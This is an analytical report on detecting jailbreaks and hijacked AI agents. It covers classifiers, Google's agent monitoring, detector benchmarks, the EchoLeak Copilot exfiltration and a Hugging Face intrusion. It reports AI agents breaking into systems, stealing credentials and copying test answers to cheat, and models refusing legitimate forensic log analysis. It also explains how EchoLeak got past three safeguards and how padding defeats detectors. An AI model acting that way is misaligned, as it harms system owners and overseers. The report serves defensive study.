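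Professionals who need the blocked material can ask for a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's announcement of its current models, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Vetting applicants helps because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may type the same question.

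### GuardrailAgent: comparing prompts with stored attacks

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector meant to catch jailbreaks on any subject by recognising the attack instead of the forbidden topic. The detector keeps three stores of examples: known jailbreak prompts, summaries of attack strategies from research papers, and answers that models gave after successful jailbreaks.

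The first check compares a new prompt with the stored prompts and computes a score from the three most similar. If that check doesn't flag the prompt, a language model (GPT-4.1 mini in the main tests) compares it with the summaries of strategies. Prompts that pass both checks go to the protected model, and a third check compares the model's answer with the stored harmful answers. If the third check flags the answer, the software saves the prompt for future checks.

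The table shows results for attacks on ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, and for 1,000 harmless prompts.

| Detector | Attacks detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent | 93.9% | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 72.0% | 0.1% |
| Prompt Guard (prompts only) | 53.5% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 39.6% | 2.2% |

GuardrailAgent caught 93.1% of the attacks from the prompt alone. This was by far the best detection rate, but it also raised 16 false alarms, compared with 6 for Prompt Guard and 1 for Llama Guard 4. If one prompt in 10,000 were a jailbreak, about 0.6% of GuardrailAgent's alarms would be real, compared with nearly 7% of Llama Guard 4's. The 7% figure is very rough because it is based on a single false alarm. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions and some role play, written by OpenAI's ChatGPT. Security questions like those Shire and Kim used would probably have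 caused more false alarms.

As with signatures, attacks that reuse text were the easiest to catch. GuardrailAgent caught all the attacks built on several well-known templates, but only 70% to 91% of those in two families that use another language model to keep rewriting the prompt. It caught 87.5% of jailbreaks collected from real use.

In a separate test, Chang and colleagues used only attacks that had drawn harmful answers from the model. The prompt checks missed 13.7% of these, and the answer check caught 15.9% of the misses, which raised overall detection by only about two percentage points, to 88.5%. In Anthropic's replay, by contrast, the answer classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had got past the prompt classifier. Chang and colleagues' answer check may catch few attacks because harmful answers vary so much across subjects that few resemble a stored one.

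GuardrailAgent's advantage is that it learns quickly. Starting with empty stores, it went from detecting 3.3% of attacks to detecting 80% after about 90 attack prompts, with no retraining. However, it can't learn this way from an attack that the answer check also misses. The checks are also slow, taking 6.8 seconds for the prompt and 3.6 for the answer, and running both costs about $9,000 per million exchanges.

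### What a narrow filter gains and what it misses

Anthropic's original filter had such a low refusal rate partly because most conversations have nothing to do with weapons. A weapons filter can ignore nearly all role play, while a detector for all jailbreaks has to distinguish harmful role play from harmless role play on every subject. The narrow subject also lets Anthropic write detailed rules and pay people to attack the filter on the specific questions it is meant to block. Rewording a request doesn't change its subject, so an attacker has to disguise the content, which often makes the model's answers less useful.

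Even when the average refusal rate is low, a few people can face a high one. If 1% of traffic concerned chemistry or biology and all the false alarms fell there, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of those exchanges ended in a refusal. Fable 5 had the same problem on a larger scale once its filter covered most of biology.

The classifiers don't detect jailbreaks on subjects outside their constitution, such as requests for help with fraud. They can also miss someone who spreads a project over many conversations, each harmless on its own. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests.

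The filter also does not detect hijacked agents. When an injected order makes the email assistant forward its user's passwords to a stranger, the harm comes from the action, and neither the order nor the assistant's reply contains anything about weapons for the filter to detect. Anthropic evaluates its models' resistance to prompt injection separately.

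## Google's monitoring of agent behaviour and data access

A company can look for hijacked agents by watching what its agents do, since a hijacked agent does harm through its actions. Google has two services for this, which can watch the same agents on its cloud. Agent Platform Threat Detection looks mostly for known signs of a break-in. Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026 and remained so in December, examines traces for behaviour that seems unusual. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* describes the two as working side by side. Both send their findings to Security Command Center, where Google's cloud customers handle security alerts.

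### Known signs of a break-in

An agent on Google's cloud runs in a container, an isolated software environment with its own files and programs. While the agent works, a watcher process records which programs start in the container and with what arguments. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists 35 detectors that use these records, all still in preview.

Most of the 35 detectors look for things that would be suspicious in almost any container, such as a program that threat intelligence has identified as malicious, a web address on Google's list of unsafe sites, or a command that searches for private keys or passwords. Another example is a reverse shell, a connection from the compromised machine to an attacker's computer that lets the attacker type commands. The reverse shell detector checks whether a program is taking its input from a remote connection.

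A few detectors can detect attacks without matching known signs. Two use a machine-learning model to judge whether a Bash or Python script is malicious, so they can catch code that nobody has seen before. Another does a limited form of anomaly monitoring, raising an alarm when a program that doesn't normally open a command shell opens one.

The watcher can take up to a minute to start, so it could miss an attack in an agent's first moments. Google keeps the collected data only when it identifies an incident. This helps privacy, but an analyst who later becomes suspicious can't review the discarded data.

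These detectors suit attacks in which someone gets a program running. When the email assistant forwards passwords, it starts no new program and only calls a mail tool it uses every day.

### Three data-access detectors

Fourteen more detectors work from logs, mostly the audit logs in which Google's cloud services record who did what. When an agent exports a table, the database service writes the log entry, so the agent cannot leave it out. Google lists five of these detectors under exfiltration, meaning data leaving the company, and the table shows three. BigQuery is Google's service for analysing large tables, Cloud SQL hosts ordinary databases, and a bucket stores files.

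| What the agent did | Log source | Default severity |
|---|---|---|
| Copied BigQuery data to a table outside the organisation | BigQuery data access logs | High |
| Exported a Cloud SQL database to a bucket outside the organisation | MySQL, PostgreSQL or SQL Server data access logs | High |
| Extracted BigQuery data to a bucket that is public or outside the organisation | BigQuery data access logs | Low |

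Nine of the fourteen detectors have a default severity of low. Google does not explain the ratings, but a likely reason is that harmless agents often do the same things. For example, *AI Agent Anomalous Access to Metadata Service* covers an agent that fetches a service account token, a temporary credential that software uses to identify itself to other services. Many agents need one to do their jobs. An attempt to read BigQuery data behind a security perimeter is also rated low, perhaps because the perimeter should block it.

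That reasoning doesn't explain the table's first and third rows. In both, company data ends up outside the organisation, yet one is rated high and the other low, possibly because exports to buckets are more common in ordinary work. A security team that looks only at high-severity findings would miss a customer list being exported to an outsider's bucket.

Another detector flags an agent's account when it looks up its own access rights, and rates the finding low if the request was authorised and high if it was not. This makes sense for catching an intruder who is trying things at random. But a hijacked agent already has the access its user gave it, so most of what it does for the attacker will be authorised.

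### An inventory agent that pages through the whole catalogue

*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of behaviour that breaks no rule but may still deserve attention. A user asks a company's inventory agent to show products 100 at a time, and the agent calls its product-listing tool repeatedly, starting from a different position each time, until it has retrieved the entire catalogue.

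If the catalogue has 20,000 items, the agent makes 200 calls. Threat Detection reports nothing because no malicious program ran, the agent was allowed to read every item, and the data left through the chat rather than an export to an outside bucket.

Anomaly Detection examines the session in up to three layers. The first consists of statistical and small machine-learning models that scan all traffic. Google has not published which statistics they use, but *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes two common ones. One is novelty, such as an account contacting a destination it has never contacted before. The other is the z-score, which measures how far a number is from its usual value:

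z = (observed value − mean) / standard deviation

If the inventory agent usually makes 4 calls per session, with a standard deviation of 3, then 200 calls give a z-score of about 65, which almost any threshold would flag. But the first layer uses only numbers, and a yearly stocktake would produce the same ones.

A language model in the second layer then examines the flagged session, including the user's requests. It gives a verdict, a severity and an explanation in plain language. If the user had mentioned a stocktake, the model could take that into account. Often the conversation won't show whether the request is legitimate, because a warehouse manager and a competitor copying the catalogue could type the same thing.

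The third layer examines single tool calls and their arguments. Here it would find starting positions of 0, 100, 200 and so on, with no page fetched twice. An agent stuck in a loop might also make 200 calls, but it would request the same page over and over. Google puts endless loops in a separate category, cascading failures, and would fix a loop by repairing the agent.

Even after all three layers, the company knows only that someone retrieved the whole catalogue in an orderly way. Whether that was acceptable depends on who the user is and what the company allows. The detector would probably also miss someone who fetched one page a day, which would copy the whole catalogue in 200 days without an unusual session.

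### How the two kinds of evidence fit together

Finding a known malicious program is strong evidence of an attack but reveals little about how the attack began, which a trace can show. If a coding agent reads a hostile web page and then runs a script that opens a reverse shell, Threat Detection should report the shell, and the trace shows which page the agent read just before. The trace alone might not be enough to identify the attack, since it could record the script only as one more command from an agent that runs many.

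In the email assistant case, by contrast, the programs and cloud logs look ordinary, and only the trace shows that the user asked for a summary but the agent forwarded passwords.

Weak evidence from both services can also add up. Suppose one session in 10,000 is hijacked, and a certain low-severity finding is 20 times as common in hijacked sessions as in harmless ones. A session with that finding has about a 0.2% chance of being hijacked. If an anomaly alarm is also 20 times as common in hijacked sessions, and the two are independent in both kinds of session, a session with both has about a 4% chance. That is still too low for an analyst to assume an attack, but it makes it much easier to decide which sessions to check first. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because an unusual but legitimate job could easily trigger both.

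### What it costs to analyse traces afterwards

Google's Anomaly Detection analyses logs separately from the running agent, so the agent never waits for it, whereas OpenAI's judge adds seconds to every check. But Google's service can't stop the first theft. One of its detectors runs about two minutes behind the conversation, and a hijacked assistant could forward many emails in that time. Somebody who saw the alarm could still prevent later thefts by disabling the agent.

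Google has a separate preview feature in which a judge model can block a tool call before it runs if the call breaks the customer's rules (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*). A company could use this feature alongside monitoring, but it would add delay.

The service also needs the full text of prompts and responses. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, customers must set up their agents to log this text, store the logs in the US and give Google's scanners permission to read them. An email assistant's logs would contain private messages and perhaps passwords, so the company would have another store of sensitive data to protect. A company that must keep such data in Europe could not currently use the service. Customers cannot select agents for monitoring unless the required logging is set up, so they may see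 few alarms because many of their agents are not monitored.

The most serious cost comes from the first layer. As in Claude Code's auto mode, the later layers never examine what the first one lets through. If the first layer flags a share *d*₁ of attacks and the later ones recognise a share *d*₂ of those, then

overall detection rate = *d*₁ × *d*₂

With 60% and 90%, the service catches 54% of attacks. A perfect language model in the second layer would raise this only to 60%.

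A hijack can be too short to stand out statistically. The email assistant needs only one search and one forwarded message. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari, 2026) tested a simple statistical model on synthetic traces. The model caught 55.4% of hijacks overall, but only 8.2% of partial hijacks, in which the agent follows the attacker for part of the session, and 23.1% of delayed hijacks, in which the agent waits before carrying out the attacker's order. Pinjari used this model only to check that the test wasn't too easy, and Google's first layer may do better. But any lightweight filter that relies on surface statistics will have trouble detecting an attack that barely changes them.

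### Accuracy figures for one detector

Google appears to have published accuracy figures for only one part of Anomaly Detection, and that part isn't mainly about hijacking. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills*, reports on a detector for token misuse, where a user makes an agent produce large amounts of pointless text that the company pays for. Google tested it on simulated legal document reviews that included routine sessions, demanding but legitimate sessions, and deliberate misuse. Adding the detector raised the share of misuse sessions caught from 29% to 76%, with no additional false alarms on the demanding work.

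The test's comparison with demanding work is useful, since a lawyer with a stack of contracts also uses a lot of tokens. But the finding of "no additional" false alarms doesn't cover those the rest of the system was already raising. Misuse of this kind also shows up in a token count, which an injected order to forward one email barely changes. The 76% is therefore weak evidence of how many hijacked agents the service would catch.

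### Sommer and Paxson's reasons for disappointment

Anomaly detection has long fallen short of its promise. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why so few organisations used machine learning to find anomalies on their networks despite years of research. They identified several problems, some of which agents make worse and others easier to solve.

Machine learning is better at recognising familiar things than at finding unfamiliar ones. A spam filter trains on many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector trains on normal behaviour and has to treat everything else as suspicious. This works only if the training data covers nearly all normal behaviour, which is difficult for agents because what is normal changes with every request. For example, searching a mailbox for a password and forwarding it is suspicious if the user asked for a summary,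 but correct if the user asked the assistant to send a guest the Wi-Fi password.

Unlike network traffic, agents come with a written statement of what the user wanted, so a detector can check whether an action serves the request instead of whether it is common. This check usually requires a language model, which has the same weaknesses as other models used as judges.

Sommer and Paxson also pointed out that errors in intrusion detection can do serious harm. They waste an analyst's time or let an attacker in, whereas a bad book recommendation from an online shop matters little. These errors are no less harmful when the detector monitors agents.

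A detector can report that something is unusual, but the analyst needs to know whether it is an attack, and the two are often different. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. Google's plain-language explanations should help, but they can't supply facts that are missing from the trace, such as whether this user may copy the catalogue. Pogorelec quotes a Google engineer who says the company is working on letting customers describe their own anomalies in ordinary language, combine them with fixed rules and test them on past traffic. That would fit Sommer and Paxson's advice to give a detector a narrow, well-defined job.

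Another difficulty was that network traffic varies enormously from moment to moment, even without an attack. Averaging over longer periods smooths out the variation. An agent's work can vary just as much, with three tool calls in one session and forty in the next, but averaging would hide the one session in which it was hijacked. How much the work varies depends on the agent. An inventory agent with a few tools has a fairly stable routine, at least until somebody gives it new tools, while a general assistant may hardly have a routine.

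Their last complaint was that researchers kept evaluating on old or simulated datasets, because real network traffic is private and little public data was available. Companies are at least as reluctant to share agent traces, because the traces contain people's emails and documents.

### Detectors of hijacked agents on two benchmarks

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how much several of these problems matter for trace detection. They first reviewed eleven earlier evaluations of trace detectors. In test sets that mixed normal and anomalous samples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total. No study varied that share, and six did not test on data from a second source.

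They then ran their own tests in a setting close to Google's, where a detector scores each finished session and sends suspicious ones to an analyst. They used two collections. AgentDrift, Pinjari's benchmark, has 12,536 synthetic sessions from five areas, including email and banking. They also used AgentDojo recordings of five models, with 2,294 hijacked sessions and 392 harmless ones.

Four of the detectors in the table were trained on labelled hijacks as well as harmless sessions, which makes their task easier than pure anomaly detection. The simplest uses ten statistics, such as the length of the session and of the tool outputs. Another adds the number of times each tool was used. A small neural network also uses the order of the tools, and a text model uses all the words in the trace. Abbasi and colleagues set each threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data.

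The last detector, AlignmentCheck, is a judge from Meta's LlamaFirewall that was not trained on either benchmark. It receives the user's request and the agent's actions and decides whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. Like auto mode's judge, it does not receive the tool outputs. The researchers ran it on two models.

The table shows results on AgentDrift. The last two columns assume that 2% of sessions are hijacked.

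| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Alarms per 1,000 sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten statistics | 79.5% | 28.4% | 294 | 5.4% |
| Statistics and tool counts | 77.1% | 19.2% | 203 | 7.6% |
| Tool order and statistics | 68.2% | 4.5% | 58 | 23.8% |
| Text model | 76.3% | 0.0% | 15 | at least 77% |
| AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 233 | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck on Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 324 | 5.4% |

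Most alerts from every detector except the text model were false, even at a 2% hijack rate, which is probably far higher than most companies face. If the rate were 0.1%, the precision of the detector with tool counts would fall from 7.6% to 0.4%. Its AUC is 0.879, so a company that looked only at AUC might well buy it.

Precision also depends on the kind of harmless session. The detector with tool counts flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of the difficult ones that AgentDrift includes to test detectors. At the same 2% hijack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were difficult. Shire and Kim found much the same with harmless prompts.

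Using two detectors in sequence, as Google does, should improve precision. If AlignmentCheck on Llama examined only what the tool-order detector flagged, and their errors were independent, the pair would catch about 58% of hijacks with a precision of about 54%. In practice, their errors probably overlap.

### Results that do not survive a change of benchmark

The text model's excellent score comes largely from clues about how the data was generated. For example, the string "2026" appears in 74% of AgentDrift's harmless training sessions but in under 5% of the hijacked ones. A detector can use this difference to separate the two without learning anything about hijacking.

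When Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, every detector had an AUC between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. The text model raised no alarms. The same types of detector reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo sessions, so the task was possible. But the highest of those scores is suspect, because five fixed phrases occur in 99.6% of AgentDojo's hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones, and a simple search for them does even better.

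This puts other published results in doubt. *DriftNet* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.983 on AgentDrift for a detector that also marks which steps of a session were hijacked. Abbasi and colleagues built their own version from the published design, and its AUC was 0.998 on AgentDrift but only 0.481 on AgentDojo. They did not have the original code, so the original detector might do somewhat better, but it was trained and tested on the same easily separated data.

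New tools caused false positives even within AgentDrift. To simulate new tools, the researchers hid the names of known ones during testing. With all the names hidden, the false-positive rate of the tool-order detector rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Randomly replacing a fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training kept the rate between about 5% and 7%. Companies often add tools to agents, so this simple fix is worth having, but it doesn't help with every change. DriftNet's stand-in has no such problem with unfamiliar names, yet its threshold still failed in new areas of work. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 10.6% on web tasks, and its detection rate fell to 34.5% on banking tasks.

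Some of the statistics also depend on text the attacker writes. Hijacked sessions in AgentDrift tend to have shorter tool outputs, and the simple detectors had learned to rely on this. Making the injected outputs longer cut the detection rate of the detector that used tool counts from 77.1% to 3.3%. An attacker can easily pad a web page, though the researchers did not check whether the longer injections would still hijack an agent.

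AlignmentCheck was the only detector that did well on both benchmarks. On AgentDojo its AUC was 0.93 with either Claude or Llama, which supports the idea of judging actions against the user's request. Running on Claude, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of harmless ones, which gives a precision of 32% if 2% of sessions are hijacked. It flagged only 6.3% of the sessions in which an attack had failed, so it mostly responds to the agent's actions rather than the presence of an injection. The Llama version had a 17.3% false-positive rate and a precision under 10%. Meta had itself evaluated AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, which may have helped, and the 32% precision is uncertain because there were only 392 harmless sessions. On AgentDrift, the Claude version's precision was 5.4%.

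### Learning only from normal sessions

Some newer detectors come closer to what Sommer and Paxson criticised, because they learn normal behaviour and flag departures from it. *Skynet* (2026) describes one that uses only harmless sessions for training and for setting its threshold, so a company could train such a detector on its own agent without collecting any attacks. It can score a session while it is running or after it ends. But the threshold gives the expected false-positive rate only as long as future work resembles past work, and the tests with new tools and new areas of work suggest how quickly that can stop being true.

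*TraceAegis* (2025) builds its profile from the order of an agent's tool calls and their inputs and outputs. Network logs can supply all of this, so a company doesn't need access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. That would avoid some of the sensitive logging that Google requires, although tool outputs can also contain passwords. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), TraceAegis reached an F1 above 0.94 but needs a labelled template for each scenario. An inventory agent might need only a handful of these, but a general assistant would need far too many.

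About half the samples in TraceAegis's test were attacks. If its precision and detection rate there were both 94%, its false-positive rate was about 6%, and at a 2% hijack rate only about a quarter of its alarms would be real. *Content-Aware Attack Detection* summarises another study, which used 35,000 synthetic traces and had a false-positive rate of 66.7% on harmless data, so a rate as low as 6% is far from guaranteed.

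### Darktrace's case for learned baselines

Companies that sell anomaly detection are more confident. Darktrace, a British security company, has built its business on software that learns what is normal in each customer's systems. Carignan (2026) makes the company's case for doing the same with agents in *When Guardrails Break*. She argues that fixed rules assume predictable behaviour, while an agent may respond differently to the same instruction or combine several permitted actions into a harmful one. A company therefore needs to know whether an action makes sense for the agent as well as whether it is allowed.

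Darktrace's Kellie Regan gave an example in November. An agent normally reads customer records in Salesforce during US business hours. One day it starts listing the contents of SharePoint, where the company keeps its documents, and opens unusual connections to outside systems. Every step may use valid access, so a permissions check finds nothing wrong.

A learned baseline should do well here, because the agent has a narrow job and departs from it in several ways at once. It would have less evidence to work with if the agent were a general assistant that used both systems every day. Regan also writes that Darktrace reduces a large company's billions of signals to as few as 20 cases that need a person's attention. That workload is manageable, but the figure doesn't measure accuracy, and Regan doesn't say how many of the 20 cases are real attacks or how many attacks were among the signals Darktrace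 discarded.

Carignan agrees with Google that no single language model should do all the work, and wants several kinds of model to check one another. Google's service only reports, but she wants software that intervenes without waiting for a person, since an agent can do a lot of damage before an analyst opens the alert. The software would block one connection or one tool call and leave the rest of the agent running, to limit the harm from mistakes. How well this works depends on the false alarms. At the rates of Abbasi and colleagues' tool-order detector, 1,000 sessions that included 20 hijacks would lead to about 14 justified interventions and 44 unjustified ones. Wrongly blocking 44 tool calls may be tolerable for an agent that writes sales reports, but much less so for one that pays suppliers.

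## EchoLeak and the Hugging Face intrusion: misuse of valid access

Darktrace's example agent stood out because it began using systems outside its normal job. But a hijacked agent can often give an attacker what he wants while staying within its job. In 2025 researchers showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, disclose a user's private data while it searched her mail and files and answered her question, as it normally does.

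### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research team of the start-up Aim Security, found the flaw and reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw became public on 11 June as EchoLeak, catalogue number CVE-2025-32711.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Labs' report. An outsider sends an employee an email that looks like normal business. When she later asks Copilot a question, its search may retrieve the email together with internal documents. The model then follows the email's instructions and puts sensitive details from the documents into its answer, formatted so that her own software sends them to the attacker when it displays the answer. The attack is called "zero-click" because she doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, though she does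 have to ask Copilot a question.

Three safeguards stood in the way, and the researchers got past all of them:

- Microsoft's injection classifier, called XPIA (for "cross-prompt injection attempt"), examined incoming content. It missed the email, which was worded as a request to the human recipient.
- A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing a link.
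- A content security policy, which is a list of the web domains a page may load material from, blocked unknown addresses. The list included a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request.

The classifier's failure is the hardest to fix. An email that asks a colleague to compile some files is ordinary office text, and a classifier strict enough to flag it would also flag many harmless emails. Such an email also falls outside Prompt Guard 2's definition of an attack. The other two safeguards were conventional software rules with gaps that a developer can close completely once someone points them out.

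Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the relevant kinds of link and image from incoming outside content, and that customers can reportedly stop it from using outside messages in some settings. Blocking outside messages gives more protection, but then Copilot can't summarise a client's email.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a production system. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against its customers, and as far as anyone knows, only the researchers used it to extract data. The attack was less new than Reddy and Gujral's description suggests. Willison (2025), writing on the day of the disclosure, had already seen attacks of this type on a dozen products, though in those the victim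 had to click a link. He blames the "lethal trifecta", his term for a system that has access to private data, takes in text from outsiders and can send data out.

The record of an EchoLeak attack would have given a detector very little evidence. Copilot could not send email by itself, so the session contained only a question, a search and an answer, with no suspicious tool call. The attacker's email told Copilot not to mention the email, and the user would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. A detector could have caught the theft from the record only by reading the full text of the answer and noticing company data inside a web address.

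### How Hugging Face noticed the intruder

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into its production systems. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards while it tested its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and the agents went looking for the answers on Hugging Face. The case shows how misuse of access is discovered, because the agents did much of their work with credentials that Hugging Face's systems accepted as genuine. It doesn't show how well anyone detects prompt injection, because no outsider had hijacked the agents.

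Hugging Face's reports describe a single agent, but OpenAI's technical report describes many, running on two models and sharing what they found. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials left in a public dataset. Others uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's processing service reveal its own passwords and then run commands. The agents then collected more credentials and gained administrator access to several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They copied answers to hacking challenges from five datasets. Hugging Face found no changes to its public models and datasets.

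The two companies' accounts, with times from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* for the end of the attack, give this sequence:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags network scanning. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and decide they need not stop the run. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's staff find an unauthorised user account and take the affected service offline. Testing resumes on 7 July. |
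| 11 July | Agents obtain credentials from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC and run their first command there at 16:07. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access. Their last action is at 14:14 UTC. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool flags unusual identity-related requests on its own systems. |
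| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, and it used AI to do so. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a language model sorts through the company's security records to separate real signals from everyday noise, and that the company discovered the attack when several signals fitted together. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) identifies two of the sources as software that monitors running programs and the central store of security logs.

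Even so, the agents were inside for about two and a half days. The monitoring software had connected the signals but had not rated the resulting alarm as critical, so it did not page the staff on call. Hugging Face said it lost valuable time as a result, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. noze's claim that nothing had correlated the signals contradicts Hugging Face's own disclosure. The break-in also began on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

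This attack would count as detected in a test of detectors. But the severity rating acted as a second threshold, and a company that measures only whether an alarm went off will not find out how many alarms fail to pass it. Google's default severity ratings for agents carry the same risk.

### What gave the agents away

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the whole campaign, nearly 7,700 of them on 11 July. Most failed. Two attempts to enter the main production database, for instance, came from network addresses that the database did not accept. These failures left thousands of records for monitoring software to correlate. A hijacked email assistant would leave hardly any such records, because it only needs to search and send a message, and its user has already permitted both.

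Some of the agents' credentials were stolen and others were forgeries that passed every check, so checking whether they were valid would not have exposed the agents, but checking where they were used from might have. ZenML reports that Hugging Face has added tools that flag a credential used from an unexpected place. These tools are a good defence against a thief, who has to use the credential from somewhere else, but they don't detect a hijacked assistant, which uses its own credentials from its usual place.

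Searching for the stolen data was also unreliable. The agents compressed and scrambled much of what they took, and a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. A rule that blocks outgoing passwords would have been unreliable for the same reason.

The reasoning the agents wrote before acting would have been better evidence. OpenAI found that when its models tried to disguise their cheating in these tests, they were highly explicit about it in their reasoning. The company says the reasoning monitor it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also has an "auto-review", in which a second model examines tool calls that need special permission. In preliminary experiments on recordings of the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every recording tested.

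Both results come from looking back at a known attack, and OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for either. An earlier alarm might not have changed much. On 27 June, staff received an alarm, correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. This rule would probably have stopped the June run, but it also means that any false alarm that takes longer than 30 minutes to clear interrupts research.

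OpenAI was slow to learn what its agents had done. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The alarm two days later concerned activity inside OpenAI that had played no part in the break-in. While investigating it, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. By then the intrusion had been over for a week, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

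In the first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is hard to reconcile with the later report, in which the link to Hugging Face emerged only after the victim had gone public. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, cites Reuters for the same order of events.

Hugging Face's investigators also had a problem with false positives. They wanted language models to analyse the attack logs, but Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Like Shire and Kim's test prompts, the logs contained attacks but were not themselves an attack. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines, and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days.

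### Two identical traces

The Hugging Face agents did things that no legitimate user of those systems would have done. But a hijacked email assistant may do only things that a legitimate user might ask it to do. Suppose two users have the same assistant, and in both sessions it ends by sending a summary to an address outside the company.

| | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Summarise this week's mail and send the summary to my accountant | Summarise this week's mail |
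| Mailbox | Twelve ordinary messages | Eleven ordinary messages, and one telling the assistant to send the summary to an outside address |
| Tool calls | One search, one message sent | One search, one message sent |
| Credentials | The user's | The user's |
| Data sent | One page | One page |

Only session B is a hijacking, but the last three rows are identical. A detector that relies on them can't separate the sessions, and Bayes' theorem shows why better statistics would not help. Let *b* be the share of sessions that are hijacked, *p*₁ the chance that a hijacked session produces this pattern of calls, and *p*₀ the chance that a harmless one does. Then

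probability of a hijack, given the pattern = (*b* × *p*₁) / (*b* × *p*₁ + (1 − *b*) × *p*₀)

If *p*₁ and *p*₀ are equal, they cancel and the answer is just *b*, so the pattern gives the detector no information. If one session in 10,000 is hijacked, a session with this pattern still has a one in 10,000 chance of being hijacked, and the detector can catch session B only by also flagging every session like A.

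In practice the two chances will differ a little. The accountant may have received such summaries before, while the attacker's address is probably new. Anomaly monitoring uses this kind of evidence, but the evidence is weak because people write to new addresses all the time.

The sessions differ in whose instruction the assistant followed, which no log entry records. The model's written reasoning may or may not mention the stranger's message, so a detector has to infer what caused the action. Researchers have tried two main methods. One removes the user's request to see whether the action still happens, and the other checks whether the action fits the request.

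### Running the agent again without the request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed the first of these in *MELON*. An assistant that sends the summary because its user asked should not send it when the request is missing, but one that sends it because of something in the mailbox probably still will.

Before the assistant acts, the software gives the same model the same tool outputs but replaces the user's request with a neutral task, such as summarising the content. The model proposes tool calls in this second run, but the software doesn't carry them out. It compares them with the calls from the real run. Since a model can word the same call in different ways, the comparison uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that NOVA's semantic tests also use. With *a* for a call in the real run, *m* for any call from the second run and τ for the threshold, the software raises an alarm if

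highest similarity(*a*, *m*) ≥ τ

It keeps all the calls from the second run, because the two runs may act on an injection at different moments.

In session A, nothing in the second run prompts the agent to email the accountant, so there is no match and the summary goes out. In session B, the stranger's message is still present in the second run. The agent proposes sending the summary to the same address in both runs, so the software stops the email. On AgentDojo, with an agent built on GPT-4o, fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded against this defence.

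Because the method compares tool calls between two runs, it misses attacks that only change a detail of something the user wanted. With the invoice that carries a criminal's account number, for example, the second run has no instruction to pay anything, so it makes no payment to match the one in the real run. The method would also have missed EchoLeak, because the data left in the text of the answer and there was no outgoing tool call to compare.

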